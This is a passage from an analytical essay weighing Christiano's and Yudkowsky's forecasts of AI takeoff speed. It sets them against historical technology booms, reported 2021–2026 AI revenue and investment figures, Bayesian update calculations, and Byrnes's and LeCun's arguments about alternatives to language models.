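AI has already had one such boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One such program chose the parts for computers sold by Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, planning to build computers that could reason and converse, and spent about $400 million on it over ten years. Britain and the United States started large programmes partly in response.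 In 1987 the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran much of the expert-system software. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations, and the Japanese project ended without producing the machines its planners had promised.

An observer in 1985 would have seen real customers and savings, fast growth, and competition between governments. This was evidence that AI was useful, but not that machines were close to human-level reasoning. The sums were far below the trillions in Christiano's forecast, so this case doesn't contradict his prediction. But a government that had set its warning threshold at $1 billion would have raised the alarm decades too early.

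Railways reached a size closer to what he had in mind. At the height of Britain's railway mania in 1847, investors put about 7 percent of national income into building lines. The same share of world output in 2021 would have been nearly $7 trillion. Earlier railways had earned good profits, notably the line between Liverpool and Manchester that opened in 1830. Share prices fell by more than half after 1845, and companies never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had approved. The crash was a sign that investors had paid too much, but it was a poor guide to the technology's importance, because railways still transformed the country.

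In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown about twelvefold in a year, but it was only about doubling. After the crash of 2001, companies were using less than a tenth of the fibre they had laid in the United States, though people later found uses for much of the spare capacity. The technology advanced steadily while investment in it soared and collapsed. AI Impacts found no jump in the capacity of transatlantic cables equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

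### A cheap start and an expensive road

Whether money came before the breakthrough depends heavily on whether "breakthrough" means the first working version or the point at which the invention had a large effect.

| Case | First working version | Large spending before a large effect? | Did the large effect follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered flight | Under $1,000, while a $70,000 project failed | Yes | Yes, after 10 to 30 years |
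| Nuclear weapons | About $23 billion | Yes, in secret and without revenue | Yes, within weeks |
| Bitcoin | Very cheap | Yes, by investors and owners of the computers that run it | Partly: a trillion-dollar asset, with little effect on the rest of the economy |
| AlphaGo | A small team in a rich laboratory | No large economic effect to pay for | No, not directly |
| AlphaFold 2 | A team in a rich laboratory | Its large effect so far is on research | In biology, but not yet in the wider economy |
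| AlexNet | Two gaming cards | Yes | Yes, over about a decade |
| Transformer | Eight chips, at a very rich company | Yes | Yes, after about five years |
| Expert systems | University research | Billions of dollars | No |
| Fifth Generation | Never worked as promised | About $400 million | No |
| Railways | An experiment at a Welsh ironworks in 1804 | Yes | Yes, though many investors lost money |
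| Optical fibre | Company research | Yes | Yes, partly after a crash |

People often build the first working version of a technology for very little money, sometimes while a better-funded group fails at the same task, so Yudkowsky is largely right about the second column. Christiano is largely right about the third, because in every case where a large effect followed, somebody had spent heavily before the effect arrived, usually in public. Only the atomic bomb had its effect almost as soon as it worked, and most of the money spent developing it had gone into factories.

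In these cases, revenue was a less reliable warning than investment. Railways and fibre had paying customers well before their largest effects, but the atomic bomb had none and AlphaFold 2 had almost none. Search advertising provided most of the money for the transformer.

The historical record supports Christiano's view only if AI also needs expensive work between its first version and its large effect. For aircraft, thousands of paid engineers did that work over thirty years. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to do most of it itself, quickly and without paid labor. He told Christiano that he worries more about AI than about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses because he is "straight-up expecting AGI to be different". If he is right, a cheap first version could account for nearly all the spending. But the spending will be very hard to miss if AI still needs a million times more computing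 after that, as the transformer did between 2017 and GPT-4.

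## How have AI revenue and investment grown since the forecasts were made?

In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected research spending to grow from about $10 billion a year on AI and $100 billion on hardware to "something more like trillions". He may have meant cumulative rather than annual spending, because he went on to describe an industry that had invested trillions in total. Spending of $200 billion a year, for example, would total $2 trillion in ten years.

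Yudkowsky said the whole picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI, like Bitcoin, could make huge profits that regulators couldn't effectively prohibit. He thought a hundred-billion-dollar industry was possible only in AI companions.

Some smaller forecasts are easier to check. Christiano expected annual revenue from tools like Codex to start below $10 million and double each year, and he expected competition to reduce the large markup on Nvidia's chips. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that very large, general-purpose models would bring in about $1 billion that year and $10 billion within another two or three years, "if not faster".

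### The record year by year

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. The annual revenue below comes from *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and the third-quarter figure from *Anthropic revised S-1*, both published by Financial Express. US rules require the annual accounts in an S-1 to be audited, but usually not the quarterly ones.

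OpenAI has not published its accounts. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, reported figures for 2024 and 2025 from leaked audited documents that the *Financial Times* had independently checked. Figures for the latest quarter are less certain because PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relied on press reports about a presentation to investors.

In the table, A means audited annual accounts, C means a company's own statement, and U means unnamed sources or unaudited leaked figures. Capital expenditure is a rounded total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. World output grew from about $97 trillion in 2021 to roughly $120 trillion in 2026.

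| Year | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Both, as a share of world output | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Not published | Not published | Close to zero | $130 billion (A) | 0.13% |
| 2022 | Under $30 million (U) | Not published | Close to zero | $150 billion (A) | 0.15% |
| 2023 | Run-rate of $1.6 billion in December (U) | $41 million (A) | Under 0.002% | $150 billion (A) | 0.14% |
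| 2024 | $3.7 billion (A) | $386 million (A) | 0.004% | $230 billion (A) | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion (A) | $4.6 billion (A) | 0.015% | $400 billion (A) | 0.34% |
| 2026 | $40 billion: third quarter times four (U) | $68 billion: third quarter times four (C) | 0.09% | Over $600 billion planned (C) | Over 0.5% |

The two revenue columns leave out Google, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers, most of which don't report what their AI models earn. The true total is therefore higher, perhaps by a lot. But simply adding the missing companies' revenue would count some dollars twice, because many firms buy access to Claude or GPT models and resell it inside their own products.

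Private investment has grown enormously too. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November it sold another $81.3 billion of shares in a record public offering, exceeding the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in the year. It has since raised $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*.

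The money has paid for much larger training runs. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in 2020, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022. Outsiders estimate that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, more than 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Data centres have grown too. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, and by 2024 xAI had opened a site with 100,000 faster ones.

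### The forecasts that did well

Christiano's 2023 guess has been the most accurate. By December 2023, OpenAI's annualized revenue was somewhat above $1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $4.1 billion in 2024 and $17.7 billion in 2025, so revenue passed $10 billion at the early end of his range.

He was also right that research spending would grow enormously. OpenAI alone spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly twice his estimate for the entire field four years earlier. But this is still far from trillions a year, and the two companies' revenue would have to grow about ninefold from its third-quarter rate to reach even $1 trillion.

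Yudkowsky asked in 2021 whether the valuations Christiano imagined would be higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, which were then about $750 billion and $900 billion. The answer is now yes for two companies that few investors had heard of at the time. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Christiano also imagined such valuations channeling a significant fraction of world output into AI, which has not happened. Even if all the capital expenditure that the four technology companies planned for 2026 were for AI, it would be well under 1 percent of world output.

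Yudkowsky ruled out trillions of dollars, so the record doesn't yet contradict him on the amount. It does count against his account of how investment would grow. He expected huge profits to attract investment, while Christiano expected investors to act largely on hope. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and then raised $122 billion. Technology companies were making large profits, but mostly from advertising, software and cloud computing, and very little from selling AI models.

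Yudkowsky also underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. He could "perhaps" see neural networks becoming as common by 2035 as computers had been in 1995 or 2005. According to PYMNTS, ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5 percent of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven, compared with roughly a billion internet users in 2005. This comparison somewhat overstates AI adoption, since opening ChatGPT once a week is much less than relying on a computer at work, but 2035 is still nine years away.

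Businesses have also adopted AI quickly. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. These customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

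### Coding tools and Nvidia

Christiano's forecast for coding tools was much too low. Starting at $10 million and doubling every year gives

$10 million × 2⁵ = $320 million

after five years, and this is an upper limit because he expected the starting figure to be below $10 million. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research note, puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at $2.5 billion of annual recurring revenue. This is a form of run-rate revenue, so it isn't strictly comparable with a year's sales. But it is nearly eight times Christiano's ceiling before the five years were up, for one product from one company. Getting from $10 million to $2.5 billion takes eight doublings, which is one about every seven months.

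Christiano had said that big jumps in value would surprise him, so his forecast missed in the direction that mattered most to him. Yudkowsky would have won a bet he had said he might accept, in which Christiano took his own forecast for Codex and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that". Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for choosing coding tools when asked where income might jump. But he hadn't predicted a jump. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

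The two men also discussed a bet on whether Codex's income would rise along a smooth exponential or look "jumpier", and Yudkowsky asked how they would measure the difference. Anthropic doesn't report coding revenue by quarter, but its total revenue shows why the difference is hard to measure. The figures below combine the filings with last year's quarterly revenue from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

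| Quarter | Anthropic revenue | Compared with the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 times |

Revenue rose every quarter rather than appearing from nothing, which seems consistent with Christiano's view. But it did not double steadily every year. It rose more than twelvefold in one year, and its growth rate more than doubled and then fell back.

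In a comment on the published conversation, Christiano predicted that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had made nearly as much in recent years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made much profit, so revenue is the only practical test. The result depends on how wide an area should be, which he and Yudkowsky never agreed on. He was wrong if the area is general-purpose chatbots and coding assistants, which earned almost nothing in 2021, but right if it is office software, because businesses were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

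The forecast about Nvidia also looks wrong so far. Christiano believed that Nvidia sold its chips for about ten times what they cost to make, because it was so far ahead of its competitors, and he guessed that the lead wouldn't last. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 65 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75 percent three years later. These margins mean that prices averaged 2.9 times production costs in the first year and four times in the last. The figures cover everything Nvidia sells, not just AI chips, but they rose when he expected the markup to fall.

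Christiano had also offered to bet that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Over the next twelve months he would have been slightly ahead, because Nvidia fell further. But by the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen more than eightfold since the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times.

He may have been early in expecting AI developers eventually to move away from GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to thezvi, and both companies design their own AI chips. Anthropic will also spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller providers. Some of the Google and Amazon spending may also go to Nvidia chips, since both companies rent them out.

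### Four answers to one question

An observer who asks how much Anthropic earns in a year can get very different answers, all of them defensible.

| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue booked in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Run-rate at the end of 2025 | $9 billion |
| Revenue booked in the twelve months to September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue of 2026, times four | $68 billion |

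The run-rate comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It is about twice the revenue that Anthropic booked during the same year because the company was much larger in December than in January. Futurum Group also gives a run-rate of $47 billion for late May 2026, which is close to the $46 billion we get by multiplying second-quarter revenue in the accounts by four.

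OpenAI's reported figures are harder to reconcile. Axios reported in late September 2026, from unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that much in September and $10 billion in the whole quarter, it earned only about $2.1 billion a month in July and August, and its revenue almost tripled in a few weeks. It seems more likely that the $70 billion includes something OpenAI hadn't yet booked as revenue, or that one of the reports is wrong. A forecaster who used the $70 billion figure would have overstated OpenAI's sales by about 75%, since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year.

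Reported revenue also depends on accounting choices. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic can report the full $100, which is gross revenue, or the $80 it receives, which is net. Futurum Group says Anthropic's gross method inflates its reported revenue relative to competitors that report net. Part of the gap between Anthropic's reported revenue and OpenAI's may therefore come from different accounting methods.

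The losses are even easier to misread. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. Most of this loss came from notes that Anthropic had issued to raise funds, which investors could convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it had not spent the money. Its operating result, which excludes this increase, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

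### Suppliers who pay their customers

Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investor as revenue. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, AI investment and Amazon's revenue both rise by $5 billion, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in three equal parts, and Anthropic is a key customer of Amazon's cloud and chip businesses, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. When Anthropic went public, six of the industry's suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) privately bought another $26 billion of its shares, nearly a quarter of the $107.3 billion it raised. Amazon can also report a gain whenever other investors value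 Anthropic more highly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon added about $50.5 billion to the value of its Anthropic shares in one quarter.

In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion, mostly for research and for running OpenAI's products. That was more than OpenAI earned from all its customers. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million, and SoftBank, another large investor, paid it $867 million. Even if both of those payments counted entirely as revenue, they would make up only about 9 percent of OpenAI's total revenue.

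So circular deals inflate investment and the suppliers' sales much more than they inflate the AI developers' revenue. Revenue from unrelated customers is better evidence that AI is useful, though much of it can come from a few customers. Five customers provided roughly $8 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Most of its customers pay by usage, so a few large ones could quickly reduce its revenue by using less.

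### Money raised, promised and spent

The total raised in funding rounds measures how much investors have committed to AI, but it is a poor estimate of how much companies have spent. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93 percent of all the money it had ever raised.

Capital expenditure is money a company has actually spent, but not all of it is for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery vehicles, and all four companies run data centres for email, video, shopping and ordinary cloud computing. Together they spent $130 billion in 2021, before there was much of a market for chatbots. If everything above that level was for AI, the AI share of the $400 billion in 2025 was about $270 billion. This is a rough guess, because some of the 2021 spending was also for AI and some of the growth since then would have happened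 without it.

The largest figures are for promised future spending. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and OpenAI has told investors that it will put about $600 billion into AI infrastructure by 2030. These promises total about $1.5 trillion, spread over several years. Commitments and valuations have therefore already reached the trillions that Christiano expected, but the industry's annual research spending and revenue are still far below that. Adding the promises to the technology companies' capital expenditure would count some spending twice, because Google and Amazon will build many of the data centres that Anthropic has promised to rent.

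Both developers are spending more than they earn, but OpenAI's losses are much larger. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, when its revenue was about $10 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for each dollar it earned. Anthropic came close to breaking even, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had returned to a loss. Anthropic's filings imply that it spent about $9.8 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first two combined.

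Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion on computers and must pay $69.8 billion of that within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can afford this, since it had $131.8 billion at the end of September and has raised $107.3 billion since. It will need more revenue to make the later payments. If it spread the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, which its current revenue would not cover even if it had no other costs.

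The technology companies have begun to seek funding beyond their own profits. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had signed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Investors were already uneasy about debt and how soon the data centres would pay for themselves. Shortly before Anthropic went public, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Its shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which put its valuation back above $2 trillion, but then lost some of that gain.

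## Does that growth show which side is right?

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. When Christiano made his 2023 forecast of about $1 billion, he argued in an online exchange with Byrnes that even that much revenue was evidence against a fast takeoff. Byrnes thought it was hardly evidence at all.

Christiano asked how much AI will be earning just before it can double the world's output every year. Supporters of the slow-takeoff view expect general AI systems to be making tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. Supporters of the fast view expect less but don't say how much less. Christiano gave them a range from $10 million, if ten people in a basement build the decisive system, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow-takeoff prediction.

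### Six steps of ten

Christiano spread the fast view's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion of revenue. That range covers six tenfold steps, so on that view there is a one-in-six chance that takeoff starts while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million, the same chance between $100 million and $1 billion, and so on.

By the time revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six steps have passed without a takeoff. The fast view gave that outcome a probability of 4/6, and the slow view gave it a probability of about 1. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the slow view should rise by the ratio of the two, which is 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps have passed, the fast view gave the outcome only 2/6, and the factor is 3. For a range from *L* to *U* and revenue *R* within it,

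factor = log(*U*/*L*) / log(*U*/*R*)

Until a fast takeoff happens, this kind of evidence can only count against it. Christiano anticipated this complaint and thought the asymmetry was unavoidable. If Alice expects the world to end on 31 December and Bob thinks every day of the year is equally likely, Bob's view becomes less plausible with each day that the world doesn't end.

Another participant pointed out that the absence of a takeoff so far also supports the view that AGI is impossible. People who hold that view also expected revenue to pass $1 billion without a takeoff, or at least had no reason to rule it out. Christiano more or less agreed, as long as "by now" meant a level of revenue and not a date. So the factor compares a slow takeoff with a fast one, and is not evidence that there will be a takeoff at all.

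### The calculation with today's revenue

With revenue of $108 billion, Christiano's factor is about 3.1. The table shows how it changes with other assumptions.

| Range for the fast view | Revenue used | Factor in favour of a slow takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million to $10 trillion | $17.7 billion (booked in 2025) | 2.2 |
| $10 million to $10 trillion | $108 billion | 3.1 |
| $10 million to $10 trillion | $138 billion (with the higher figure Axios reported for OpenAI) | 3.2 |
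| $10 million to $100 trillion | $108 billion | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | $108 billion | 2.0 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | $108 billion | 1.7 |
| Everything above $1 trillion | $108 billion | 1 (no update) |

The disputed revenue figures matter very little. Even if the developers missing from the total earn as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the factor is only 3.6. The choice of range, which nobody can look up, matters more. Christiano offered to raise the upper limit to $100 trillion, most of the world's current output, because a fast takeoff isn't strictly ruled out before then.

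How much a factor of 3.1 changes someone's opinion depends on where they started. When Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at 30 percent, he gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. The factor would reduce that to roughly 4 to 8 percent. Someone who started at 90 percent would still be at about 75 percent, and someone who started at 99 percent would be at 97 percent.

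For this reason, one participant didn't see why Christiano was annoyed with Yudkowsky for not acknowledging the evidence. Yudkowsky could accept the whole update and still think a fast takeoff was most likely. Christiano answered that a factor of two is about as much evidence as anyone gets in messy subjects. Ten such factors would lower someone's confidence from 99.9 percent to 50 percent, so a person can't keep ignoring a couple every few years. That seems right, and the evidence should get stronger if revenue keeps growing. At $1 trillion, the factor on Christiano's original range would be 6.

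### A theory with no revenue forecast

Byrnes objected that the range wasn't his. He expects a fast takeoff, meaning that less than two years will pass between people widely understanding how AGI algorithms could work and AI having transformed everything. But he doesn't consider language models an early form of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff has no bearing on what they will earn. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't imply any particular half-life for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Physicists don't treat this as a failed prediction, or assume that the law gives equal probability to every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe.

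If only brain-like systems count, there has been no revenue so far, so revenue gives no evidence for either side. Byrnes would forecast language model sales in the ordinary way, based on what the models can do and how large their markets are.

Christiano replied that Byrnes can hold any view he likes about AGI, but his claim about takeoff speed also implies that no other AI will transform the world first. If language models did that, the takeoff would be slow. So some amount of revenue from language models must count against Byrnes's claim, even if that amount is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

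Christiano saw one realistic way out, which was to expect AGI so soon that other kinds of AI wouldn't have time to grow. This doesn't fit Byrnes very well, because in June 2026 he was still guessing 5 to 25 years. If revenue merely tripled every year, it would grow from $108 billion to $10 trillion in a little over four years. Byrnes's view therefore requires growth to slow down a lot, which is itself a forecast about language models.

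Byrnes's next objection was that everybody should have expected AI to earn $1 billion. He put the translation industry at about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using a bad free translation website in the 1990s. A theory deserves no credit for predicting what its rivals also predicted. In the formula, his objection raises the lower limit to $1 billion, which makes the factor 1 when revenue is $1 billion. On that assumption, he was right in 2023 that there was nothing to learn. But revenue has since climbed two more steps, and the same assumption now gives a factor of 2.

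It also isn't clear that $1 billion was obvious. *hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay from around 2021, reports a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus whose median scenario had OpenAI's GPT models earning $1 billion from customers over four to five years. OpenAI earned $3.7 billion in 2024 alone. The forecast suggests that informed people hadn't taken even $1 billion for granted from the class of AI Christiano was counting, but it isn't a fair test of Byrnes's claim, which was about every kind of AI short of AGI.

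Byrnes also thought the dollar figure added little once he had taken account of what language models could do. He was mostly surprised that it was so low, since the information technology industry takes in more than $1 trillion a year. Christiano said he did care about the number. It hadn't been obvious to him beforehand that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code, so he watched revenue as a rough measure of how general the automation was. Without such a measure, he said, people who were shameless enough could dismiss each new accomplishment as not real thinking "up through the end of days".

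Byrnes has a point about double counting. A programmer who uses Claude every day already knows much of what she could learn about coding from Anthropic's sales. But she doesn't know whether Claude is equally useful to insurers, and revenue gives her some evidence. Byrnes's comparison with the rest of the industry is also weaker now, because $108 billion is about a tenth of the trillion he mentioned.

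### Where would language models stop?

Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as the internet, cars or the printing press and then level off. That would be huge by everyday standards, but he thought it wouldn't change how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano asked where the plateau was, whether seeing language models at $10 billion or $100 billion was no evidence at all, and what principle makes $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible.

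The participant who had defended Yudkowsky answered that some people divide thinking into a weak kind and a strong kind that scales into general intelligence. These people look for signs of the strong kind in a model's output, and if they see none, revenue doesn't change their view. They can put a dollar figure on the limits of weak thinking, the participant said, but only with many further assumptions. Christiano replied that he had seen only vague accounts of the distinction and wanted a description of the tasks that language models can't do.

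Byrnes later gave a partial answer. In his rough picture, language models recombine concepts that people already had. AGI would have to invent concepts no one has thought of, notice where its beliefs conflict, fix them, and permanently learn the result. It would also have to keep repeating this process without going wrong, somewhat as AlphaZero did. He thought language models could do a little of this but couldn't keep it going, and he expected them mainly to assist clever people, not replace them. He added that he could be totally wrong.

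He has never published his full argument. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an essay from April 2023, he explains that if his ideas about what language models lack are right, publishing them could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. That is a reasonable reason not to publish, but it leaves other people with little of his argument to evaluate.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the essay saying that he stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs haven't plateaued, since Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, yet none of them will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while always being bad at others that AI would need to transform the world. This would be a plateau only in the sense that a chess program will never score above 50 percent on a test that is half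 chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

The new wording makes his view harder to test with revenue, because a product that keeps improving can keep earning more. But Christiano's question still applies in a slightly different form: how much are the things that language models will be good at worth? If they are worth $50 trillion a year, Christiano will have been right about the economy even if Byrnes was right about the algorithm, because the world will be unrecognisable before brain-like AI arrives.

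In a discussion that month, Byrnes was more definite about his view that language models are just research tools. He said that they are, and always will be, worse than humans at the kind of research that produces a new AI paradigm, even with far more training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. One reader thought this was a fair description of the models of 2026, but saw a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AGI, which companies might follow within several years. Sales won't settle this disagreement, and even Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is only weak evidence, because leading a well-defined project falls far short of inventing a new paradigm.

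### Growth can be too fast for a slow takeoff

Rapid growth in AI revenue poses a problem for Christiano's test of a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He explained why in a comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay arguing that AI could improve gradually but barely affect world output until just before it became transformative.

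Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. When AI output goes from 1 to 3, the total goes from 2 to 4, which is the first doubling in a single year. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, so the total roughly doubled from 1 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output, which this example leaves out, would complete that doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff.

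OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about 4.3-fold from 2024 to 2025. If AI output grew at that rate, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin after AI had raised world output by only about 43 percent over the previous four years. Christiano would have to call that takeoff fast, because world output would not have doubled over four years first. Continued growth at this rate would therefore contradict his forecast about world output, even though it supports his forecast about revenue.

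Christiano anticipated this, and in the same comment he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by this definition, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. He put nearly all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary and gave less than 10 percent to scenarios in which AI leaps ahead with hardly anything in between, so he had not adopted Yudkowsky's view.

He also expected people and AI together to produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would slow the transition. Part of this gain would come from people and AI being good at tasks of different lengths, and he put the chance at perhaps 30 percent that this alone would make the takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought the effect was small enough to ignore and considered this a central disagreement.

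Christiano said the biggest question was probably how large AGI revenue gets before transformative AI. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is slow depends heavily on how one values speculative investments in AGI. Current revenue is still in that lower range. At 4.3-fold growth, it would take about three years to reach even $10 trillion.

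People who cite the AI boom as proof of a gradual takeoff have a problem if they also expect transformative AI within two years. Two more years of growth at the same rate would bring revenue to about $2 trillion, or less than 2 percent of world output. Eight years after Christiano's original essay, one commenter similarly argued that AI had produced no discernible effect on world output, so anyone who expects transformative AI soon should expect what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. Another replied that takeoff had already begun, since AI was speeding up programming and mathematics, but under conditions that the old models hadn't allowed for. That may be true, but Christiano predicted a world in which crazy things were already happening everywhere, and they aren't yet.

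### Important, transformative, first

The growth in revenue could support three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that current AI is economically important. The revenue is very good evidence for this, but it doesn't show whether Christiano or Byrnes is right, because Byrnes was already willing in 2023 to suppose that language models would matter as much as the internet.

A second claim is that this kind of AI, made larger and better, will become transformative. Christiano thought revenue and investment would almost certainly rise fast if this were true, and gave about a 25 percent chance that they would if it were false, which he considered generous. Such growth is therefore about four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He said he had moved from 25 percent to 50 percent on whether scaled-up deep learning "is the real deal" and would lead to transformation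 soon. Multiplying his initial odds of 1 to 3 by 4 gives 4 to 3, or 57 percent, so he moved slightly less than his own estimates imply.

The weak point is the estimated 25 percent chance of a boom happening anyway. Investors have put large sums into railways, optical fibre and expert systems, with very different results, so a boom isn't rare enough to be strong evidence by itself. If one would happen half the time anyway, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and someone whose initial credence was 25 percent should raise it only to 40 percent. Revenue has grown about a hundredfold since Christiano made the estimate, and a boom of this size is presumably less common than the one he had in mind, but nobody knows how much less common.

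For revenue to give warning, it must also be true that no other route to transformative AI gets there before language models, and the evidence for that is thin. Byrnes notes in his 2023 essay that there may be several workable routes, and that he could be right even if language models keep improving, as long as they slow down enough for something else to get there first. Sales of language models can show how quickly that route is advancing, but not how close the others are.

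The history of technology offers better evidence on this point. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. His counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, a simple idea that people overlooked for a long time. But bat design never attracted anything close to the hundreds of billions of dollars a year being spent on AI.

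The boom might even be delaying the route that worries Byrnes. He guessed in 2023 that scaling up models competes with searching for better algorithms, so he thought a pause on giant training runs would probably backfire if the decisive system were unlike a language model. If he was right, heavy spending on scaling slows that search and gives language models longer to become transformative first, though no one can tell from revenue alone how much longer.

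## Are alternatives to today's leading approach visible and funded?

Several of the researchers who built modern AI agree with Byrnes that transformative AI will need something other than a bigger language model, and investors have given three of them more than $1 billion each to try another approach. Whether bigger language models will be enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

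### What the critics would build instead

Yann LeCun, the bluntest of them, won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He argues that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence because they can't predict what their actions will lead to (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thinks they have done so well because language is easy compared with the physical world, which would explain why programs can pass the bar exam but nobody can buy a domestic robot.

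He wants to build a "world model", which would learn how situations develop, largely from video. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of what the next frame will contain, rather than every pixel. If a glass is falling off a table, the system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

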